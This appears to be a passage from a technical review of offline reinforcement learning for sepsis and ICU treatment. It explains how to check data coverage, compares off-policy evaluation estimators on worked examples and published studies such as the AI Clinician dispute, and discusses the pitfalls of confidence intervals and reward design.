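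The form of the reward also matters, because in most sepsis studies the only reward comes at the end, so the worst a departure can do is cause the death of a patient who would have survived. If the policy copies a fixed expert but departs at some point for 30% of patients, it can raise mortality by at most 30 percentage points, however many steps follow. For a fixed ε, this limit grows no faster than the number of steps, but it is still far too high to be reassuring.

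*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding error as milder when states and actions are discrete, and cites a 2024 analysis in which changing only the training objective could remove the penalty for longer sequences. When actions are continuous, the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that this can happen even when the learner does as well as possible on the expert's own states, and that longer demonstrations do not prevent it. These are worst cases from control theory, and nobody has shown that patients with sepsis behave like them, but they are a reason for extra care with policies that choose doses on a continuous scale.

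Pei and colleagues saw small differences build up in their own data when they compared a network trained to copy clinicians with their model of clinicians' behaviour. The two had the same architecture but different random starts, and the copy drew its actions from somewhat more concentrated probabilities. Their probabilities differed by a factor of more than 20 in only 0.19% of decisions. Yet the effective sample size was 2.46 out of 500, because the ratios between the probabilities multiply over a stay. If the copy gives each of one patient's ten doses 1.3 times the probability that the behaviour model does, and each of another patient's ten doses 0.8 times, the first patient gets about 130 times the weight of the second. The effective sample size therefore measures how far the two sets of probabilities drift apart over a whole stay, not how many patients would reach a state that the records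 lack.

### Counting the records

The simplest way to look for thin data is to make a table with a row for each state, a column for each action and the number of records in each cell. These counts are often smaller than you would expect from the size of the database. Gottesman and colleagues had 19,275 patients with an average of 13 blocks each, or about 250,000 decisions, and used 80% of them for training. With 750 states and 25 actions, there are 18,750 cells, so the average cell holds about 11 decisions. But clinicians choose some actions more often than others. If they gave vasopressors 17% of the time, as in the AI Clinician study, about 34,000 decisions would be spread across the 15,000 cells that involve a vasopressor, or about two per cell.

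It is better to count patients than blocks of time. A patient who spends ten blocks in the same state on the same dose adds ten records to the cell but only one death or survival. How many patients are enough depends on the difference one hopes to detect. The standard error of a survival rate $p$ estimated from $n$ patients is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 50% survival rate is 29 percentage points with 3 patients, 9 points with 30 and 5 points with 100. Records of 30 patients given the same dose in the same state can therefore show that the dose is disastrous, but not that it is 5 points better than another. The minimum number of patients should rise with the number of doses compared, because each dose is another chance for a lucky result.

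To apply the table to a particular policy, one looks up the cell for the policy's action in each recorded state and works out how many of these cells are too thin:

$$\text{thin share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\left[n(s_i,\pi(s_i)) < m\right]$$

Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of patients who received action $a$ in state $s$, and $m$ is the chosen minimum. Researchers should fix $m$ before they learn the policy. Zhao argues that coverage checks must come before policy optimisation. One practical reason is that a researcher who already has a policy with a high estimated value will be tempted to lower $m$ until the policy passes.

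The thin share covers only states that patients reached under clinicians' care. To check where the policy would lead, one can simulate patients under it using the estimated transitions and count the records in the cells they reach. This will catch some problems, such as the patient with six high doses of fluid in a row, but it will miss others because the estimated transitions are least reliable where records are thin.

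### Measuring distance instead

When a policy uses the patient's readings directly, without sorting them into groups, no two states are identical and there is nothing to count. One can instead measure how far a state and action lie from the nearest recorded ones. Wanjari joins the patient's normalised readings and the action into one list of numbers, $\phi(s,a)$, and averages the distance to the $k$ closest entries in the records:

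$$\tilde{U}(s,a) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k}\left\lVert \phi(s,a) - \phi_j \right\rVert_2$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of the $k$ nearest entries. Wanjari uses 10 of them so that one stray record does not make a region look well covered. He treats the 30% of records with the smallest distances as a safe core and lowers the reward of the rest as their distance grows.

Using distance makes sense if a treatment's true value can change only at a limited rate as the patient's readings change, because an estimate that is accurate at a recorded point then cannot be far wrong close to it. Nobody knows that rate for patients with sepsis, and it may be high near a physiological limit, where a small further fall in blood pressure makes a large difference.

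Wanjari calculates his distances in advance for the actions in the records, to adjust the training. To check a finished policy, someone has to calculate them for the actions it recommends, because a recorded dose can have close neighbours while the recommended dose in the same state has none.

The result also depends on the scale of each reading and on how the actions are coded. In one common numbering of the 25 combinations, from 0 to 24, action 4 is the highest vasopressor dose with no fluid, and action 5 is a little fluid with no vasopressor. If the distance uses these numbers directly, these two very different treatments appear similar. With dozens of readings, two patients can also seem close because they match on many that hardly matter, even though they differ on blood pressure and lactate.

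### Sorting the results by severity

Even if the records are too thin for only 3% of all decisions, those decisions may all involve patients in deep shock. Researchers should therefore plot both the share of decisions with thin records and the disagreement with clinicians against severity, in bands narrow enough to separate the extremes. For their maps, Tan and colleagues split patients at a SOFA score of 8, which puts a patient with a score of 9 in the same group as one with 20. A two-way split like this could easily have hidden the disagreement in the 2017 study, where the policy departed from physicians only at scores above 15.

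*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) shows in simulated cases that a positive average can hide poor results in high-risk cases. The agent asks questions before it decides on treatment, and its training examples contained too few high-risk cases. Its average value was +0.337 over all cases but -0.285 in the high-risk ones. When the researchers removed every high-risk example from training, the agent never chose emergency treatment.

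Further training did not fully repair the gap. Before it, the agent trained on too few high-risk examples produced at least one ideal response in twelve attempts for every high-risk case. Two kinds of reinforcement learning raised its average value in these cases to +0.092 and +0.040, but the share of cases with at least one ideal response in twelve attempts fell from 100% to 14% and 36%, respectively.

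### What a count misses

A high count for a treatment in a given state is reassuring only if the patients in that state are alike. Suppose a state contains 100 patients with low blood pressure. Eighty have healthy hearts and received a high dose of fluid. The other 20 have failing hearts, so their doctors gave them little fluid. If the summary of the patient leaves out heart function, the policy may recommend the high dose for all 100. The table shows 80 patients who received that dose, but none of them had a failing heart.

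Merging states raises the counts but makes this problem worse. If researchers sorted the same 200,000 decisions into 100 states instead of 750, the average cell would hold 80 decisions instead of 11, with no new information about any patient. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients' measurements into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process four times with different random starting points for the clustering algorithm. The later policies recommended the same treatment as the original in only 26% of cases on average. With 200 states, agreement with the original fell to 14%. Wherever two such policies disagree, at least one of the recommendations depends partly on where the boundaries between states happened to fall. An analyst can repeat the count under several groupings to see which cells stay well filled.

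A state can also leave out what happened just before. Jia, Burden and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, looked for sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so its effects change quickly with the dose. A sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can push it too high or disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians therefore change the dose gradually.

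Jia and colleagues trained a double deep Q-network on MIMIC-III. Its lowest vasopressor level was zero, and its highest had a median of 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Doctors usually regard any dose above 0.5 as high. For each of 2,160 test patients, they checked whether the dose ever jumped between these two levels in a single step. They then trained a modified policy that took the change from the previous dose into account, and penalized it during training for jumps of this size.

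| | Share of time with a vasopressor | Patients with a jump between zero and the top level |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 15% | 57 (2.6%) |
| Learned policy | 38% | 756 (35%) |
| Modified policy | 24% | 170 (7.9%) |

The original policy would have put more than a third of patients through a change that clinicians made in about one patient in forty. The modified policy would still have made such jumps about three times as often as clinicians did. The usual checks did not reveal this problem. Mortality was lowest where clinicians' doses matched the original policy's, and the original policy's estimated value seemed to be higher than that of the safer, modified version.

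A table of states and actions could also miss a lack of data on sudden dose changes. Zero may be a common dose in one state and the top level a common dose in the next, so both cells can be well filled even though the records lack patients who went from one dose to the other within four hours. An analyst can find this gap by counting pairs of successive doses as well as single doses. *ICU-Sepsis* (2024), a simulator built from real patient data, gives the same warning about policies that use only the current state.

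Long time steps can also hide changes. In a daily summary, a patient who collapsed at noon may look much the same as one who was stable all day. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* uses one decision every 24 hours and lists as a limitation that this may miss rapid deterioration and increases in vasopressor dose.

### Reading the thinnest cells with clinicians

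No clinician can review 18,750 cells, so a sensible review starts with cells where the policy recommends a treatment that few patients received, taking the sickest patients first. The clinician should see the records behind each cell as well as the count, because no formula for distance or sample size would pick out misleading cases. For example, of three patients who survived an unusual dose, one may have had the dose mistyped, another's blood pressure may have recovered before the drug took effect, and the third's doctor may have known something that the database does not contain.

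Gottesman and colleagues recommend that experts also review the states, to judge whether each one is a meaningful group of patients and includes everything important for the decision. This catches the problem of the failing hearts before a policy exists. They also advise researchers to study only decisions with enough data to evaluate, since no one should expect to find an excellent treatment in the records if clinicians never tried it.

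The records lack some combinations of patient state and treatment because of clinicians' habits, and a doctor may reject a dose only because it is unfamiliar. For a moderate dose in a moderately ill patient, that possibility is a fair reason to seek better data before accepting or rejecting the recommendation. But when a policy recommends no treatment for patients with a SOFA score of 20 and the records contain no untreated patient with that score, no data support its estimate of the benefit, and a clinician can reject the recommendation without waiting for more data.

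## Estimating how patients would fare under the policy

A policy can recommend only treatments that many similar patients received and still be worse than usual care, so researchers also estimate its value, for example as the share of patients who would survive under it. Off-policy evaluation does this by reweighting the recorded patients, fitting a model that predicts outcomes, or combining the two. The same policy can look excellent by one method and harmful by another.

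### Reweighting the recorded patients

Suppose clinicians give a high dose to one in four patients in a given state, and the new policy would give it to all of them. Importance sampling counts each patient who received the high dose four times and ignores the others. If nothing that affects survival also influenced who got the high dose, the reweighted patients' outcomes are a fair estimate of outcomes under the policy.

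For a whole stay, each patient's weight is a product with one ratio for every decision:

$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T_i} \frac{\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of decisions for patient $i$, π is the new policy and $\pi_b$ is the behaviour policy. The formula leaves out the probabilities of the patient's responses because, given the state and the treatment, they are the same under both policies and cancel out of the ratio. The method therefore needs no model of how patients respond to treatment.

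Ordinary importance sampling divides the weighted sum of outcomes by the number of patients, and weighted importance sampling divides it by the sum of the weights:

$$\hat{V}_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i G_i \qquad\qquad \hat{V}_{\mathrm{WIS}} = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i G_i}{\sum_{i} w_i}$$

$G_i$ is patient $i$'s total discounted reward. The ordinary estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many sets of records would equal the true value. But a few enormous weights can push any single estimate far outside the range of possible outcomes. The weighted estimate always lies between the worst and best recorded outcomes, but it has some bias. If only one patient has a weight above zero, the weighted estimate is that patient's outcome, however good or bad the policy is.

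Both versions assume that clinicians at least sometimes chose each treatment the policy would choose in a given state, and that the state includes everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. They also need the probability that clinicians would choose each treatment, which researchers have to estimate. Errors in these estimates multiply across decisions. If the estimated probabilities are 10% too low at each of 13 decisions, the weight is about four times too high. In *Reliable Offline Policy Evaluation for Individualized Mechanical Ventilation*, Volkers, Smit and Krijthe therefore check the calibration of their model of clinicians' behaviour as well as its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives an action a probability of 20%, clinicians choose it about 20% of the time.

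A per-decision version weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point, so a later disagreement does not erase an earlier reward. This helps when rewards come throughout the stay, but it does not change an ordinary estimate when the only reward is survival at the end, as in most sepsis studies.

*EHR-MPC* (2026) uses a weighted per-decision estimate for a sepsis policy whose reward at each step is the improvement in the SOFA score. The formula caps each ratio at 10 to keep the weights from growing too large. Three capped ratios in a row can still produce a weight of 1,000, and the cap adds bias because it shrinks the weights of the patients whose treatment most resembles the policy's. The formula also divides by the sum of the weights across all patients and steps, so the result is an average improvement per step, which isn't directly comparable to a value summed over the stay.

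### How many patients the estimate rests on

If a policy allows only one action in each state, a patient's weight is zero unless every recorded decision matches the policy's. If decisions are independent, about a quarter of 13-step histories match throughout when agreement is 90% per decision, but only about 1% do when it is 70% ($0.7^{13} = 0.0097$).

Successive treatment decisions for a real patient are not independent. A patient who needs no vasopressor at eight in the morning will probably not need one at noon, and short, uneventful stays are the easiest to match from start to finish. The 25 patients whose treatment fully matched the sepsis policy of Gottesman and colleagues stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour blocks, compared with the usual 13. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that offline learning will be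 most reliable for refining existing practice, because more patients can be used to evaluate a policy when it is close to what clinicians already do.

The weights of the remaining patients can also differ greatly. The usual summary is the effective sample size:

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If ten patients all have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is 10. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, it is 10,000 / 8,290, or about 1.2, because the tenth patient's outcome almost entirely determines the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues' figure of 25 is the number of patients with non-zero weights. The formula can give a lower number but never a higher one.

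The effective sample can be small even when the database is large. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) reports an effective sample size of 93.6 from 44,894 patients in a stroke registry, with the largest weight nearly $10^{15}$.

A large effective sample size is weaker evidence than a small one, because the formula measures only how even the weights are. Suppose a policy gives each recorded course of treatment a hundredth of the probability that clinicians gave it. Every weight is then 0.01, and the effective sample size equals the full number of patients, although 99% of the treatment courses the policy would produce are absent from the records. Volkers and colleagues had a related problem with ventilation policies they trained to have a large effective sample size. The values were large, but the policies were no closer to clinicians' practice. Dutta, Liu and Tang, in *Clarifying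 Uncertainty Quantification in Off-Policy Evaluation*, also object to treating the effective sample size as proof that an estimate is reliable, since it is only an approximation.

The mean weight is a useful second check. It estimates the probability that the policy would produce a course of treatment that clinicians also sometimes produce, so it should be close to 1 if the records have no gaps. In the example above it is 0.01. Researchers have to calculate it from the raw weights, because rescaling the weights to a mean of 1, as Pei and colleagues do before reporting theirs, removes this check, although it leaves the effective sample size unchanged.

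Chance can also lower the mean weight. Suppose one patient in 10,000 has a weight of 5,000, which accounts for half of the expected mean of 1. About nine out of ten samples of 1,000 patients would contain no such patient, and their mean weight would be around 0.5 even though clinicians sometimes give the treatment. A mean far from 1 is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the missing patients would have done well or badly.

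### Fitting a model instead

Model-based evaluation estimates how patients move between states and then works out what would happen if the policy chose the treatments. With estimated transition probabilities $\hat{P}$ and rewards $\hat{r}$, the value of each state satisfies

$$\hat{V}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\left[\hat{r}(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s'\mid s,a)\,\hat{V}(s')\right]$$

For a policy with 750 states, this is a system of 750 linear equations. The method can use a patient whose treatment matched the policy for only one block, because it joins that block to blocks from other patients. Its estimates therefore vary much less from sample to sample than those from importance sampling. But joining patients is valid only if the state is complete. If the state leaves out heart function, the model may join the morning of a patient with a failing heart to the afternoon of a patient with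 a healthy one.

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates the future reward directly, without a table of transitions. It begins with a rough guess $Q_0$, often zero everywhere, and improves it in rounds. In each round it looks for the function $f$ that best fits the recorded steps:

$$Q_{k+1} = \arg\min_f \sum_{(s,a,r,s')} \left(f(s,a) - r - \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'\mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')\right)^2$$

If the initial guess is zero, the first round accounts for only the immediate rewards, and each later round adds rewards from one step further ahead. The policy's estimated value is then the average of $\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)$ over patients' first states. The update resembles Q-learning, except that it averages over the policy's choices in the next state instead of taking the highest value.

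Fitted Q-evaluation does not take a maximum over treatments, so it does not select for overestimates. But if the policy came from maximising values learned from the same records, it already favours treatments with inflated values, and evaluating it on those records can inflate them again. Using different patients for the evaluation removes some of this chance error, but does not help when the policy recommends treatments that clinicians never gave to similar patients. Like model-based evaluation, fitted Q-evaluation also assumes that the state is complete and that the chosen kind of function can represent the true values.

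Doubly robust estimation starts from a fitted model and uses importance weights to correct its errors on the recorded patients:

$$\hat{V}_{\mathrm{DR}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\hat{V}(s_{i,1}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\gamma^{t-1} w_{i,t}\left(r_{i,t} + \gamma \hat{V}(s_{i,t+1}) - \hat{Q}(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\right)\right]$$

$w_{i,t}$ is the product of the ratios up to step $t$, $\hat{V}(s)$ is the average of $\hat{Q}(s,a)$ over the policy's choices, and $\hat{V}$ is zero after the last step. The term in round brackets is the model's error at that step. If the model is right, the errors average out to zero and the weights hardly matter. If the model is wrong but the weights are right, the correction removes the model's bias. "Doubly" refers to these two ways of avoiding bias. In any part of the records where clinicians never gave the policy's treatment, no weights can be right, so the estimate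 depends on the model alone.

The correction also brings back some of the instability of importance sampling. Pei and colleagues note that true returns in their study must lie between -1 and 1, but a doubly robust estimate can fall outside that range. The weighted version divides by the sum of the weights at each step, which steadies the estimate but adds some bias.

### The estimators applied to Policy A

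Policy A, from the example of a thousand invented patients, treats nobody. Clinicians treated all 100 severe patients and none of the 900 mild ones, so the behaviour policy gives every recorded action a probability of 1. Under Policy A, each mild patient therefore has a weight of 1 and each severe patient a weight of 0. Of the 900 mild patients, 45 died, so weighted importance sampling gives an estimated mortality of 5%, but the true figure is 13.5%.

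| | True mortality | Weighted importance sampling | Mean weight | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 9.5% | 9.5% | 1.00 | 1,000 |
| Policy A: treats nobody | 13.5% | 5.0% | 0.90 | 900 |
| Policy B: treats all severe, 120 mild | 9.5% | 10.1% | 0.88 | 880 |
| Policy C: treats half the severe | 11.5% | 7.4% | 0.95 | 950 |

The estimator ranks the most dangerous policy first and the safest of the three last. Its figures for A and B are the mortality among patients whose care matched each policy, the same misleading comparison as before. Weighted importance sampling reduces to that comparison when clinicians and the policy each have one fixed treatment for every state.

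The effective sample size is reassuring throughout. For Policy A it is 90% of the patients, well above the 10% minimum in one common rule of thumb. Policy A's mean weight of 0.90 shows that a tenth of the patients are missing. The mean weight is slightly lower for Policy B, because the records also lack mildly ill patients who received treatment. That second gap happens to be harmless, but nobody could tell from the weights which of the two gaps leads to deaths.

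Ordinary importance sampling divides by all 1,000 patients, so it effectively gives the missing patients a reward of 0. How good or bad an outcome that 0 represents depends on how the researchers score the outcomes.

| Scoring | Clinicians | Estimate for Policy A | True value of Policy A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death -1, survival 0 | -0.095 | -0.045 | -0.135 |
| Survival +1, death 0 | 0.905 | 0.855 | 0.865 |
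| Survival +1, death -1 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The missing patients count as survivors if survival scores 0, which makes Policy A look better than the clinicians, and as deaths if death scores 0, which makes it look worse. With the symmetrical rewards common in sepsis studies, Policy A ties exactly with the clinicians. The true values rank in the same order under all three scorings, so a ranking that changes with the scoring is another sign of a gap in the records.

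A fitted model does no better, because severity and treatment always occur together in these records and a model can predict the deaths from either one. A model that uses only treatment predicts that 5% of untreated patients die, which gives a mortality of 5% under Policy A. A model that uses only severity predicts that 5% of mild patients and 50% of severe patients die regardless of treatment, which gives 9.5%. Both models match the recorded death rates exactly. A model in which all untreated severe patients survive would also match them, as would one in which they all die, so the records are compatible with any mortality from 4.5% to 14.5% under Policy A.

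Doubly robust estimation would correct the model's mistakes about the mild patients. If the model predicted that 8% of them die, the weighted errors would bring the figure back to 5%. The severe patients have a weight of zero, so the correction doesn't change the prediction for them, and the doubly robust estimate is again 5% or 9.5%, depending on the model.

People who work with real records worry about policies very like Policy A. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, point out that a policy of never treating critical patients could get a misleadingly high value. Clinicians rarely withhold treatment from such patients, so the weights of the patients who died would tend towards zero, and the estimate would lose most of the negative rewards.

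### The estimators on sepsis records

Gottesman and colleagues compared the estimators on policies they had learned from MIMIC-III. They randomly split the patients 50 times, each time learning a policy from 80% of them and evaluating it on the rest. The reward was +100 for survival and -100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95.

The model-based estimates for the learned policy varied little between splits, but at 50 to 70 they were far too high to be believable. Over a stay of 13 blocks, discounting reduces the final reward to $0.95^{13}$, or 51%, of its full value. At the recorded mortality of 21%, clinicians' care was therefore worth about 0.51 × (79 - 21), or 30. With stays of the same length, a value of 50 would require that almost nobody dies. A value of 70 would require that nobody dies and that stays fall to about 7 blocks.

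The unweighted per-decision and doubly robust estimates were wrong by many orders of magnitude, even though true values cannot exceed 100. Gottesman and colleagues then used the weighted versions, which gave plausible estimates, but they see the failure of the unweighted versions as a reason to be cautious about the weighted ones too.

They then estimated the value of four policies: the learned one, the clinicians' own, one that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. The learned policy seemed to beat the clinicians' under the weighted doubly robust estimator, but that estimator relies partly on the same overoptimistic model. Under weighted per-decision sampling, which uses no model, the advantage disappeared and never treating had the highest estimated value of the four.

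The explanation is the same as for Policy A. Only patients who received neither drug can match a policy of no treatment, and they were at lower risk to begin with. Discounting also favours short stays. A survivor who leaves after 3.7 blocks, the average for patients who matched the learned policy, contributes about 83 points, compared with 51 for one who leaves after 13. An estimate based on short stays can therefore be higher than the clinicians' even if the same share of patients survive.

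*Position* (2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, reports that this sensitivity is common. In more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, the results changed substantially with the evaluation metric and the definitions of states, actions and rewards. In some settings, random baselines did better than the learned policies.

### The dispute over the AI Clinician

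The AI Clinician's high estimated value came from weighted importance sampling. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that across most of the original study's 500 models, a policy of giving no drugs had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' policy. They asked how not treating patients with sepsis could be better on average.

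They also tried to reproduce the method with 5,366 patients from MIMIC-III, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors, and divided the stays into one-hour steps instead of four-hour ones. About 40% of these patients died, which corresponds to a value of 15 to 20 for the clinicians' care. The best learned policy had an estimated value of 40, which corresponds to a mortality of about 30%. But for the one patient whose treatment they plotted, the policy recommended neither drug for much of the time between hours 20 and 35, while the patient's mean arterial pressure was below the recommended 65 mmHg.

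Jeter and colleagues blamed the estimator. Some patients die despite the best possible care. Those deaths count against the clinicians but hardly count against a policy that would have treated the patients differently, because the estimator gives those patients little or no weight when it evaluates the policy.

Komorowski and colleagues replied that the comparison with the no-drug policy was unfair. When weighted importance sampling evaluates that policy, it discards everyone who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest patients. They denied that the AI Clinician's evaluation has the same problem. The AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than clinicians do, and they argued that a strong bias towards healthy, untreated patients would have led it to recommend no drugs most of the time. They added that the clinicians' policy is closer than the AI Clinician's to giving no drugs, but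 still had the lowest value of the three.

Neither argument answers the criticism. Komorowski and colleagues used importance sampling only after policy iteration had produced the 500 models, to choose among them and to estimate the chosen model's value. A bias in the evaluation would therefore not show up as a tendency to recommend no drugs. The low value for clinicians doesn't test the bias either, because it reflects all patients, including those who died despite full treatment. The estimate for the AI Clinician rests mostly on patients whose doses resembled its recommendations, and those patients could be healthier even if many received a vasopressor.

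Jeter and colleagues made a similar mistake in the opposite direction when they suggested that the policy could learn to avoid being penalised for bad outcomes by acting differently from clinicians in hard cases. Policy iteration does not use the importance weights, so the policy cannot have learned this from them. The choice among 500 models could still have favoured a policy that happened to differ from clinicians in those cases.

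The reply is stronger on the reproduction. Komorowski and colleagues objected that a different model, trained on a small part of the data, provides little evidence about their own results. They also argued that deciding when to start a drug is among the hardest decisions, so patients who never received one belong in the study. They questioned the plotted patient too, whose clinicians had tolerated a pressure of about 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor. The clinicians may have had a reason that isn't recorded in the database. One unusual patient can't show how the AI Clinician treats low blood pressure in general. But the concern has wider support, because the other learned policies recommended minimal treatment for the sickest patients.

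The reply also offered two pieces of evidence that the system was sound. One was that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients in the training data had received the recommended treatment. Most recommendations were therefore probably not wild guesses, but a treatment that 5% of patients receive still has a weight of up to 20, and two such treatments in a row can give a weight of 400. So even if each treatment a policy recommends is common enough in the records, there may be very few patients left to evaluate the policy on. The reply gives no effective sample size.

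The other piece of evidence was a simulation of 2.5 million patients under the clinicians' policy, using the estimated transitions. It gave a mortality of 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data, and stays of 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42. The match is close, but it tests the estimated transitions only under the policy that produced the records. Both models for the thousand invented patients reproduce the clinicians' mortality exactly, yet both are wrong about Policy A.

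### Opposite results for a sedative

Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, used two estimators side by side. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that may help prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care. Their policy chose a dose every six hours. The reward was +1 at the end of a stay without delirium and -1 when delirium occurred. They trained the policy on 2,531 admissions in Seoul and tested it again on 274 in Salzburg.

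| | Fitted Q-evaluation: policy | Fitted Q-evaluation: clinicians | Weighted sampling: policy | Weighted sampling: clinicians | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | 0.390 | -0.051 | -0.475 | 0.283 | 3.33 of 2,531 |
| Salzburg | 0.186 | -0.436 | 0.923 | -0.251 | 8.00 of 274 |

In Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation ranked the policy well above the clinicians, but weighted sampling ranked it well below them. Lee and colleagues say that the effective samples are too small to evaluate the policy with reasonable certainty. They still count the Salzburg result as a strength, because the policy's lower confidence limit was above the clinicians' upper limit under weighted sampling. That result deserves little weight because the effective sample was 8.

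The Seoul estimate was also unstable. Lee and colleagues divided the admissions into five parts and evaluated a policy on each. The policy scored higher than the clinicians by weighted sampling in four parts, but it scored -0.902 in the other, and the pooled estimate was negative. They had given the recommended dose a probability of 0.99 and split the remaining 0.01 among the other doses to avoid weights of exactly zero. But a single dose that differs from the recommendation still makes the numerator of a patient's weight more than a thousand times smaller, so this hardly increases the number of patients who meaningfully affect the estimate.

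The upper confidence limit for the policy in Salzburg was 2.667, although no admission can score above 1. The weighted formula given earlier can't produce such a result because it averages recorded outcomes, but a version that normalises the weights separately at each step can. That version may have been used here.

The clinicians' numbers are the most useful in the table because their true value is known. The clinicians produced the records, so the average recorded reward directly estimates how well they did. In Seoul, 1,721 admissions ended without delirium and 810 with it. If each admission with delirium incurs one penalty, the average is 0.36 before discounting, which fits the 0.283 from weighted sampling. Fitted Q-evaluation gave -0.051 for the same care, an error of about 0.33. That is large compared with the policy's supposed advantage of 0.44.

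The same problem appears in all five parts. Weighted sampling gave the clinicians a value between 0.27 and 0.29 in each part. Fitted Q-evaluation gave them values ranging from -0.57 to 0.44, and in three parts it scored random dosing higher than the clinicians. The results don't show whether the errors affect the policy and the clinicians equally and so cancel out when the two are compared.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha, 2026) reports a policy that scores higher than clinicians on three estimators: 9.18 against 8.60 by weighted importance sampling, 18.42 against 17.76 by fitted Q-evaluation, and 17.80 against 17.50 by the weighted doubly robust method. All three agree on the direction, which is encouraging. But the clinicians' care has only one true value, and two of the estimates for it differ by more than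 9 points, while the policy's largest advantage is 0.66. If the three estimators use the same rewards and discounting, at least one of them has an error many times larger than any of the reported advantages.

### Confidence intervals and the best of many models

Researchers usually calculate a confidence interval for the estimate by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of patients at random from the recorded ones, allowing repeats, recalculate the estimate, and do this hundreds of times. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which patients happened to be in the sample. But resampling can't add patients who were never in the sample. For Policy A, every resample consists of untreated mild patients and treated severe ones, so the interval is narrow, lies around 5%, and excludes the true 13.5%.

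In their reply, Komorowski and colleagues defended the bootstrap as accurate enough for high-risk applications. They acknowledged that weighted importance sampling is biased, but argued that it approaches the true value as the data grow. That holds only if the records contain the treatments the policy would choose, and even with a database of tens of thousands of patients, the estimate can depend on only a handful of them.

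Volkers and colleagues show how a confidence interval can mislead when a few patients carry most of the weight. They studied one ventilator setting, the driving pressure, in 7,281 patients from MIMIC-IV. One of their policies had a high estimated value and reassuring bootstrap results. But two of the 1,457 test patients carried 71% of the total weight (46% and 25%), so the effective sample size was below 4. At least one of the two appears in about 86% of bootstrap samples, so most of the recalculated values depend on one or both of them. When they removed both patients, the estimates became more variable and the lower confidence limit fell.

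That policy was one of 40 they learned from different random splits of the same data. The policies' estimated values had a standard deviation of 53 points on a scale from -100 to +100, and 47.5% of the policies were no better than the clinicians. With so much variation, the best of 40 will look good even if none improves on usual care. An interval calculated for the best policy alone doesn't account for its selection from the 40. Evaluating that policy on patients whose records weren't used to choose it avoids this problem, if enough of them received the treatments it recommends.

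To compute confidence intervals for their fitted estimators, Pei and colleagues fitted the models once and kept them fixed while they resampled the patients 500 times. This is far quicker than refitting the models each time, but the intervals leave out uncertainty about the models themselves. In Seoul, fitted Q-evaluation gave a 95% confidence interval of -0.077 to -0.025 for the clinicians' value. The average recorded outcome was 0.283, which is outside that interval.

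## Checking whether the reward measures what treatment did

A value estimate, however accurate, only shows how much reward a policy would earn. Whether a high reward means patients would benefit depends on which reward the researchers chose. A policy can earn a high reward without helping anyone if the reward leaves out harms, comes too late to judge single decisions, has missing or wrong values, or mainly reflects how ill patients were at the start.

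Because a value is a sum of rewards, it includes any errors in them. Let $J(\pi)$ be the value of a policy under a reward that measures the effect of treatment correctly, and let $B(\pi)$ be the total error that the policy would collect under the reward actually used. The apparent advantage over clinicians is then

$$\left[J(\pi)-J(\pi_b)\right]+\left[B(\pi)-B(\pi_b)\right]$$

An error in the reward cancels out if it is the same size under both policies, but not if it depends on the treatment. In that case, a learner that maximises reward will favour the treatments whose reward is overstated. Adding more patients doesn't shrink this error. Conservative learning keeps a policy near the recorded treatments, but it still optimises the wrong reward.

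### Rewards that leave out harms

Whether a patient survives is known late, so many studies base the reward on measurements that change sooner. Such a proxy can improve while the patient gets worse, as when too much fluid raises blood pressure.

Some proxies respond to the treatment itself. One reward in Tan and colleagues' comparison penalises a rise in the SOFA score or blood lactate. The cardiovascular part of the SOFA score goes up when a patient receives a vasopressor, so a learner can lose points for starting the drug even when the patient needs it.

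In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) worked with clinicians on a reward for choosing ventilator settings. Each hour earns up to 1 point, depending on how many of seven readings, such as blood oxygen and heart rate, are in a safe range. On its own, this would favour keeping patients on the ventilator, because 100 hours in range would earn twice as many points as 50. The researchers therefore subtract 1 point for every hour, so a perfect hour scores 0 and extra hours bring no gain.

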